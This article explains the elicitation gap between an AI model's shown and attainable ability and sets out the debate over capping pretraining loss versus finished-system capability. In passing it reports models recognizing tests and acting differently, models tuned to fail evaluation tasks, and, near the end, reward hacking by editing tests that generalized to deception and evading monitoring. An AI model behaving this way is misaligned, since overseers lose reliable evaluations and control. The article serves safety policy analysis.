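# The gap between what AI models show and what they can do, and whether limiting latent capability prevents sudden jumps

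## What the elicitation gap is and how it can produce a jump

The elicitation gap is the difference between what an AI model achieves in ordinary use and the best it can achieve with elicitation, which means writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it compute for longer, or training it further. Most of the research concerns large language models, because the same model can fail a task in one set-up and pass it in another. The gap matters for safety because developers and governments decide what to allow based on the ability they have measured. Closing the gap can raise measured ability quickly, without anyone pretraining a new model.

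### How a model is made and used

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model is called a base model.

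Developers track this stage with the pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens in a text held back from training, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (2 in this case), so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

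A low loss describes only the base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, concedes in a November 2026 essay that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity.

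A base model continues text, which is often different from doing what a user wants, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, illustrates the relative scale of pretraining and post-training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its developers pretrained the 7-billion-parameter base model on 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a middle stage. The reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning version used about 105,000 prompts. Prompts and tokens are different units, and a model may write many long answers to one prompt, so the ratio overstates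 the difference in computing. The developers made several finished models from that one base: one reasons at length, another follows general instructions, and a few went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

After a model is trained, a user or product team writes the prompt and decides how much inference compute to use, which means how many tokens the model may produce while it works. They may also put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, using scaffolds, and having copies of the model criticize one another.

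For example, a web server might fail to start because of a typo in a settings file. Given a description of the fault, the base model may continue in the same style, perhaps with a second forum post complaining of the same fault. The fine-tuned model answers with a list of likely causes. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks, it may reason through the list and put the settings file at the top. Including the error log in the prompt narrows the search further. Inside a scaffold, the model can open the file, correct it, restart the server and read the result, and a larger token allowance lets it try again if the first repair fails. The improvements after reinforcement learning came from the prompt, the scaffold and the token allowance, with no change to the model's weights.

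METR (2024), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a sequence of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its 195 tasks included server repairs, programming puzzles and rough numerical estimates, and each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens. In a simple scaffold with two tools, the raw base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, though this probably understates its ability because METR worked on its prompts for only a day or two. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained from the same base, succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added tools, reworked the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the figure to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two scaffolds adapted from public projects, AutoGPT and LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same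 model, which shows that a poor scaffold can hide a model's ability.

### Shown ability, attainable ability and the budget

Let S stand for shown ability: what a model achieves under standard use, with the prompts, tools and token allowance that ordinary users get. Let A(B) stand for attainable ability: the best the model can achieve under any elicitation that fits within a budget B of money, time and skill. The elicitation gap is then

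G(B) = A(B) − S.

S and A must be measured on the same scale, such as the share of tasks solved on one test, or points on a capability index, which combines many tests into a single score. The choice matters somewhat, because on a test with a maximum score of 100%, the gap must shrink as S nears 100%, regardless of how the model is changing.

Attainable ability is defined only for a given budget. Suppose S is 30. A hobbyist with a free weekend might get the model to 35, while a well-funded laboratory with access to the weights might get it to 50. The gap is 5 for the hobbyist and 20 for the laboratory, and both figures are correct. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so A(B) never falls as B grows. It also has no natural limit that could serve as a "maximum ability" without a stated budget, because with unlimited money someone could keep training the model on new data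 until it had little in common with the original.

People who test models already work with a budget, B, even when they do not call it one. AISI notes that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. METR's guidelines for evaluators (2024) target the ability that outsiders could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", where "plausible" sets the limit that B represents.

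The same METR guidelines divide the failures that make up a gap into those with an easy, general fix and those without an obvious one. The easily fixed group includes refusals on ethical grounds, answers submitted unchecked with most of the token allowance unused, and bugs that cut off the instructions. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept belongs to the other group. Some failures fall in between because they come from behavior that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out. An evaluator may count an easily fixed failure as a success, and so estimate A without doing all the elicitation. METR presented this scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures actually fall into these groups.

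Reports of shown ability also need to state the set-up used. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capability that omits the elicitation settings is only a claim about one test configuration. They audited the academic literature on language models and found that just 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. One remedy is to report two numbers, as Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* does for predictions. It gives one forecast for agents that nobody has optimized and another for agents with better scaffolds, tools and prompts.

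Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as elicitation here, so A(B) includes whatever training within the budget achieves, whether it uncovers an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Researchers disagree about which happens, but the arithmetic is the same either way. A also covers any method that someone could find within the budget, even if no one has found it yet. A tester's best score is therefore a lower estimate of A, and the gap the tester reports may be smaller than the real one.

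### From a gap to a jump

Rearranging the definition gives S = A − G. Compare two dates, keep the budget the same, and write Δ for the change between them:

ΔS = ΔA − ΔG.

A model's shown ability can rise because its attainable ability rises, because the gap between the two shrinks, or both. Both could happen if, over half a year, a developer built a slightly better base model and released it with a much better scaffold and post-training method as part of the standard product.

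| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable ability, A | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Elicitation gap, G | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Shown ability, S | 30 | 50 | +20 |

The change in S is 5 − (−15) = 20. Higher attainable ability accounts for 5 of those points, and narrowing the gap accounts for the other 15. If S had been rising by about 5 points every half-year, users would see four times the usual progress, even though attainable ability was rising no faster than before.

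A capability jump is a rise in S well above the earlier trend over a short time, so the same 15 points spread over five years would hardly count as one. A large gap makes a jump possible, but whether one occurs depends on how fast somebody closes the gap. Some ways of closing it are quick, since a new prompt or scaffold is ordinary software that a company can send to every user at once.

If attainable ability stays fixed, the jump cannot exceed the gap. S can never pass A, so a model at 30 with an attainable ability of 50 can gain at most 20 points. This guarantee holds only for the budget B that the 50 assumes. Someone who spends more than B, or has skills that B left out, can go further. The guarantee is weakest for models whose weights are public. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that post-training or scaffolding methods might improve radically after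 the weights are released, and that a developer probably cannot build a test that stands in for the entire machine-learning research community.

A small gap does not prevent a jump caused by a rise in A, so a developer could elicit every model perfectly and still be surprised by the next one. Suppose the gap stays at 5 while a new round of pretraining raises attainable ability from 55 to 75. Shown ability then rises from 50 to 70, a jump as large as the one in the table, though only 5 of those 20 points were latent in the earlier model.

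A limit on A, by contrast, fixes the highest level that S can reach but not how far below that level S currently is. Under a cap of 55, one model may show 50 and another 10, and the second could jump 45 points without breaking the limit. Limits can also let progress build up outside any existing model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that under a limit on pretraining, companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not yet use, and could catch up very fast once the limit was lifted. This reserve, known as an overhang, is not included in G, because G describes a model that already exists.

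### Why a jump undermines safety decisions

Developers test a model, choose safeguards to match the results, and then decide whether to release it. Some have written this process into safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The developer names in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons, and bases its decisions on whether tests find them. Governments rely on the same measurements. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, notes that "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability, depend on accurate evaluations. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

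With the numbers from the table, such a framework might set the threshold for extra safeguards at 45. The developer tests the model in its standard set-up, measures 30 and releases the model without the extra safeguards, although its attainable ability is already 50. If a user finds the better scaffold a month later, the model passes the threshold with its weights unchanged, and the test result is still accurate for the set-up that the developer tried. The developer can still add effective safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

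METR gives further reasons to actively elicit a model's abilities rather than only test it as it stands. Someone who steals the model, or an employee of the lab, might fine-tune it. Even if nobody can get at the weights, many users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

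The usual protection is a safety margin. METR's example protocol adds one to cover gains that the developer makes before the next round of tests and gains by reckless or malicious outsiders. The ability a model later shows can be at most S + G + ΔA, where S and G are today's values and ΔA is the rise in attainable ability before the next test, so the margin has to be at least G + ΔA to cover every case within the budget. For the model in the table, the maximum is 30 + 20 + 5 = 55, which requires a margin of 25 points. But a developer's tests directly measure only S. The developer has to estimate G through elicitation and forecast ΔA.

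Those two terms are hard to estimate from past scores. Suppose attainable ability rises by 10 points a year and shown ability by 5. Published scores then rise at a predictable rate while the gap widens by 5 points a year. After four years the gap has grown by 20 points, which can't be seen from the trend in shown ability. A safety team that planned its monitoring and its next release around that trend could then face several years' worth of expected progress in a single product update.

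People who want to avoid sudden jumps disagree about what to limit. Pachocki of OpenAI would limit progress in pretraining, with common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan regards loss as a flawed basis for a limit and would look at the finished system. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he proposes a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Others would bring out abilities early by working deliberately on prompts, tools and scaffolds, so that the gap stays small and later investment releases less latent capability.

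## The case for limiting progress in pretraining

Pachocki argues for a limit on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He works from a deliberately simplified picture of AI development, in which the surprising abilities arise during pretraining and then become usable through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Pachocki calls the base model a compressor, because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent tasks. A compression program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A token given probability one half takes one bit, and a token given probability one eighth takes three. The pretraining loss is therefore the average size of a compressed token, in different units. To compress the text further, a model has to learn regularities it has missed.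 In a large enough body of text, these include how programs behave and how proofs work, and nobody chooses which of them the model learns or in what order.

The clearest example Pachocki (2026) gives in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September, is reasoning. GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, or intermediate steps written out before the answer, and OpenAI then trained models specifically to do this. Pachocki describes the first encouraging results of that work, in mid-2023, as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought".

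Pachocki holds that pretraining raises attainable ability (A in S = A − G) and that later methods mostly close the gap (G). If so, a cap on pretraining would limit A, whatever prompts or scaffolds people invented afterward.

The argument depends on a usable distinction between pretraining and later training. In 2025, Pachocki himself questioned whether pretraining and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages at all, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*. He concedes in the November essay that new algorithms can blur the phases, but thinks they are still distinguishable. The argument also depends on later training adding little ability of its own, which researchers dispute.

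### The loss values and the abilities that came with them

OpenAI has tracked the loss of its base models on held-out data for years, and Pachocki published the series from GPT-3.5 onward. The third column of the table gives e^−L for each loss L, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
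|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model tried on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

The first ChatGPT and the models that have produced new results in mathematics are only about ten percentage points apart in the third column. Small differences in loss can accompany very large differences in what a model can do, at least when other things change too.

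The test data is OpenAI's own code, which the Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on results on this code to judge its progress in pretraining. He left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because their training data makes their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability. He describes these two models only by their abilities: GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

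Because the table uses loss on code, the loss listed for "fluent conversation" measures how well GPT-3.5 predicted a software company's programs. A model with more code in its training data might score better without conversing any better. Pachocki must therefore be treating loss on code as a proxy for the general quality of the base model. That is plausible for models from one company with broadly similar training data, but less so as the data changes.

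The essay relies most on its mathematics result. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When the researchers moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began answering questions that some of them had thought about for years, and the answers appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki, who once worked in a neighboring field, calls the experience "deeply surreal". He expects further abilities of this importance at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them today.

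### A limit with a condition attached

Pachocki wants developers to agree in advance on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it. The limit would apply to a quantity they can track across laboratories, and the achievement would be a concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs (usually other models) that read a reasoning model's intermediate steps for signs of misconduct. After reaching that milestone, developers could move to the next limit, which would have its own condition. The limits could also be based on measures other than loss.

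The condition concerns monitoring because Pachocki expects current methods of checking whether a model pursues its developers' intended goals to degrade further as loss falls. He also expects models to recognize more often when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so developers would have less reliable tests for the models most likely to surprise them. He also asks developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, and on how to attack one another's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

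Much of the plan is still unspecified. PYMNTS reported that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The range of 0.68 to 0.7 is an extrapolation about where new abilities may appear, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), rather than the proposed limit.

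Pachocki prefers loss to benchmark scores because benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. GPT-4 left little room for improvement on the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those two models would fail most modern tests. No single test covers the whole period, but loss has stayed usable throughout.

The obvious alternative is to limit computing power, but such a limit could miss capable models that were trained more efficiently. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit because a large part of recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently, according to a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *thezvi* (2026). Microsoft may be an example. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff in October that the company had used a quarter of the computing power to pretrain a stronger base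 model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he is right, a computing limit that stopped OpenAI's model could still have allowed Microsoft's.

### Why Pachocki thinks time is short

Pachocki thinks AI could greatly speed up AI research by contributing to just one part of it, the search for better pretraining algorithms, while people still do most of the rest. In his view, this danger would come earlier than the scenario people usually discuss, in which models assist and then replace human researchers at every stage until the process runs without people.

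He reasons by analogy with mathematics, where models went quickly from producing little of note to producing many important results. He sees no reason why the same could not happen in deep learning research. Researchers have repeatedly missed simple ideas for years, so a model good at finding them might find many in a short time. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI would also help research on alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work could keep up with pretraining at full speed.

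Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, reduced the argument to four steps. A number gets smaller as models get better, clever ideas make it smaller, and better models are better at having clever ideas. It is unwise to race around this loop until models are too capable for people to monitor, align and control. This case for limiting pretraining doesn't depend on any particular ability appearing at 0.7. A cap would interrupt the loop at the point where a better model helps to produce its successor.

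There is only modest evidence that the loop has already started. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. He reports "meaningful design contributions" from AI to the most recent models, without saying how much they lowered the loss. The analogy with mathematics is also loose. A computer can check a formal proof, but a new pretraining method has to be tested in experiments that take time and computing power, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiment. The need for experiments could slow progress considerably, so 2027 is better read as a date he cannot rule out than as a forecast.

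### Who supported it, and how far

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay most strongly, calling it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile." In the same post, which appears in NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026), he hoped that the field could agree on common limits, but he did not name a value at which OpenAI would stop. Barak's four steps end with a warning against racing, which a person could accept without accepting perplexity as the measure.

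Outside the company, support was mainly for publishing the figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR said she was very glad that OpenAI had done so and hoped others would follow. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on in many possible schemes for slowing development, but she did not endorse this one. Suleyman said Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and, with OpenAI's permission, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data. He placed the model in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more cautious comparison than the one he had made to staff a month earlier. In his statement, he did not promise to stop at any level of loss.

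Microsoft was well placed to take part because it is a major investor in OpenAI, had access to the test data and used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Other companies would find a direct comparison much harder.

### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

The first difficulty he lists is comparison across laboratories, because developers train and test on different data. He believes they can find measures that work across laboratories if they commit to openness.

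He also accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Loss is an average, so it can improve while the important part gets worse. Suppose a text has nine routine tokens and one decisive one, such as the condition that stops a program from deleting the wrong files. Model X gives each routine token a probability of 0.5 and the decisive one 0.6, for a loss of (9 × 0.693 + 0.511)/10, or about 0.67. Model Y gives each routine token 0.7 and the decisive one only 0.1, for a loss of (9 × 0.357 + 2.303)/10, or about 0.55. Y has the lower loss but would probably get the condition wrong. Such cases partly cancel out over millions of varied tokens, so loss can still be a fair guide to general quality, but it is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill.

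Perplexity also leaves out advances made after pretraining, chiefly chain-of-thought reasoning, and Kaplan built his reply around this weakness.

The remaining problem is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable in principle, so the loss has a floor above zero. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's data is 0.6, going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed 0.08 of the 0.39 above the floor, or about a fifth. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 0.06 of 0.16, which is well over a third. With a floor of 0.3, the two steps would remove about 12% and 13%. Developers who spaced their limits evenly could therefore be allowing a much bigger step in ability each time, and they couldn't tell from the loss alone.

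### Does lower loss explain the new abilities?

Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after the models existed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values, and Pachocki agrees that the thresholds were not clear beforehand. This weakens the table as evidence, because anything that improved over the same years would also correlate with the falling loss. Mowshowitz makes this objection in his newsletter. He accepts the account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the correlation reflects everything getting better over time. A real test would be to predict in advance that a named ability will appear at a loss of 0.70 and not at 0.74, but Pachocki makes no such prediction for the coming range.

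The published series also has a long flat stretch. On Mowshowitz's reading, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the finished models improved enormously. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links a general acceleration in capability to roughly the time when reasoning models arrived and developers turned more to reinforcement learning. The losses may not be comparable, however, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If one tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and another into 90, the same quality of prediction gives a loss of 0.90 per token with the first and 1.00 with the second. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

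OpenAI's best-known mathematical result shows how many factors can change at once. In September the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. An unreleased model produced the proof in 88 hours, using as many as 10,000 agents and about 130 billion output tokens on that problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To "Millennium Prize Math Problem" In Just 88 Hours* (2026). OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the system to write proofs that a computer could check, and human researchers carried key ideas between groups of agents. The work cost millions of dollars, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reported.

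Pachocki's account of the Slack thread does not name the model, so the proof may or may not belong to the same episode. According to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August and set it to work on the open problems after hearing rumors on 1 September. Pretraining a leading model normally takes far longer than four days, so the training that began in late August was probably a later stage on top of an existing base model. That would make it hard to credit the proof to pretraining alone.

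OpenAI could separate the causes by giving an older base model, with a loss of about 0.9, the same reinforcement learning, agents and token allowance as the newer one, and setting it the same problems. If the older model failed where the newer one succeeded, the difference would be due to lower loss. Pachocki reports no such comparison. He does report that OpenAI had posed open problems to earlier models for over a year, and that the important results came with the upgrade. This before-and-after observation is better evidence than a trend line, though the upgrade may also have included changes in post-training.

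A defender of the limit can accept nearly all of this and argue that the uncertainty is a reason for the limit. If developers knew that a loss of 0.70 brought a particular skill in, say, designing pathogens, they could prepare safeguards against that skill and carry on training. They need a general limit because they don't know which abilities will appear and, as Pachocki warns, may not be testing for them. This argument requires only that a substantially lower loss tends to bring important new abilities of some kind, and that developers might not notice them in time, so the table doesn't have to predict anything.

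I have no good rebuttal to this argument for caution, but it doesn't justify any particular number, because we know as little about what happens at 0.74 as at 0.70.

The monitoring condition helps developers choose the first limit. They could set it just below the lowest loss at which they have already tested and monitored a model, and keep it there until their tools improve. However, the effects of later training are also unknown. Nobody can predict what a much larger round of reinforcement learning will bring out of a base model whose loss stays the same, and a cap on pretraining would still allow developers to do that training.

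## The case for limiting the finished system instead

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026, twelve days after the OpenAI essay appeared, and published Anthropic's pretraining losses in return. Both men want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight while its aims remain uncertain. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he also accepts Pachocki's main points in favor of loss, including that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But he opposes using loss alone as the line that developers agree not to cross.

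### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan compared each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, as hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains. In its usual form, the method treats a model's result on a benchmark as

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts two models on one scale even if they took different tests. The units are arbitrary, so a gain of 10 points may not mean the same thing in practice at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

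机器之心 reports these figures. IT之家, another Chinese outlet, gives matching figures for the three Sonnet models and for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
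| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so the Claude losses can't be called better than OpenAI's. As Faisal notes, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

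OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 scored 22 points above it at almost the same loss. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss, and most of the gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A cap set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

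Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on Epoch AI's own index, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If AECI is about as precise, the 2.9-point gap between the first two Sonnet models could be noise, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is too wide for that. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. That may understate OpenAI's scores relative to Anthropic's, but it affects comparisons within one company much less.

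OpenAI's loss curve is nearly flat for a long stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, credits OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In April 2024, midway through this stretch, the best score on Epoch AI's index began growing 90% faster. That score covers every company, so it shows only that the field as a whole accelerated while OpenAI's loss barely changed. The tokenizer change that might distort OpenAI's curve came with GPT-4o, so it can't explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses.

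In 2026 the pattern reversed. METR's analysis of 24 November, which 机器之心 cites, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, without a similar acceleration in the capability index. The table shows how much the capability gain for a given drop in loss can vary. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss fell by 0.002, then 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while loss fell by 0.141.

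### Did these gains escape the cap or use up a reserve?

If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below a loss of 0.90, OpenAI could still have built GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The cap would have allowed reasoning models, one of the largest changes in what AI could do, so it would not have prevented surprises for people relying on it to do so. This conclusion follows from the published figures, regardless of what later training does to a model.

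A defender of the cap can accept this history but explain it differently. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki holds that later training mostly brings out what pretraining created. If he is right, the nearly constant loss would mean that attainable ability hardly changed, and that shown ability rose because the gap narrowed. GPT-4o would then have had a gap of at least about 22 points, for any budget large enough to cover the training that produced o3. A cap would still have let OpenAI bring out this unused ability, but would have prevented it from adding more through better pretraining.

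The comparison with GPT-4.5 gives this reply some support. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answered without the long reasoning that OpenAI trained into o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. If reasoning training had added to GPT-4.5 the 15.5 to 22 points by which o1 and o3 beat GPT-4o, it would have reached between 152 and 159, above o3. On this view, a cap that stopped GPT-4.5 would have stopped the model with more latent capability, as Pachocki wants a cap to do. This estimate assumes that the gain carries over in full from one base model to another, which it may not.

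Anthropic's models from 2026 are further evidence for this. Among the seven in the table, AECI rises as loss falls, with one exception. The August internal model scored 1.6 points below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss, but a difference that small could be noise. Loss may therefore predict AECI fairly well among models that one company post-trains in similar ways. But Anthropic also built the models in nearly the same order, so general improvement over time could explain the pattern.

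The word "bounds" is a more serious problem for the reply. Attainable ability depends on the budget, and developers keep raising the budget for reinforcement learning. A cap on loss fixes the base model, but A(B) can still rise as B grows, perhaps for years. In May 2024 nobody could have worked out from a loss of 0.904 that a score of 149 was within reach. Even if a ceiling existed, a safety team couldn't have used it to decide how large a margin to leave. Some researchers also believe that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities as well as bringing out old ones. If so, the pretrained model may not set a firm ceiling.

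Gains at a fixed loss can also come from a better-pretrained model. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis claimed in 2024 that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used it to generate training data and judge answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in January 2025 that a larger model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The method is real, though, and it affects both arguments. If a smaller model learned from a larger one, its unchanged loss would not reflect what the larger model's pretraining contributed. A cap would restrain such gains only if it covered every model a company trains, including those it never releases.

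The reserve argument also makes the 2026 figures more worrying. If OpenAI's loss fell much faster than its measured ability rose, loss may matter less than Pachocki thinks, or OpenAI may have recently built up a large reserve of latent capability that post-training has yet to bring out. The two curves don't show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the next jump could come from models that already exist.

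### Making the number look worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under a cap, a developer would want its loss to look high, and 机器之心 reports several ways in which Kaplan thinks this could happen without weakening the model after reinforcement learning:

- Developers normally shrink the size of each adjustment to the weights near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change this schedule and report a worse figure.
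- It could train the base model partly on some other objective, or use text diffusion, which refines a whole noisy passage repeatedly instead of predicting one token after another.
- It could let the format of the test text drift away from the format the model saw in training.

Even without intending to cheat, a team choosing between two equally good training methods would have a reason to prefer the one with the worse loss. Kaplan argues that this costs a company almost nothing, because no customer pays for a low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than a choice of training method.

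He is right about the difference in cost for a product already on sale. The difference is less clear for a model still in development. A company could test a version that has had only light reinforcement learning, pass, and then continue training. Customers would never use the weaker version, so getting the low score would only delay the company briefly. An index limit therefore needs a rule requiring a new test after any substantial further training. Auditors could also make loss harder to game, for example by checking the training schedule and fixing the format of the test text. But new training objectives would keep creating cases that their rules didn't cover.

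### More reinforcement learning in place of pretraining

Kaplan expects that if only pretraining were capped, developers would take smaller, cheaper base models and put them through much more intense reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token prediction into that later stage, where the cap wouldn't count it. He thinks this approach could be more dangerous than the one it replaced.

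His reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score, which may differ from what the developer intended. If a coding exercise counts as solved whenever the automatic tests pass, a model can earn the reward by editing the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of such training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026) describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations outside their training.

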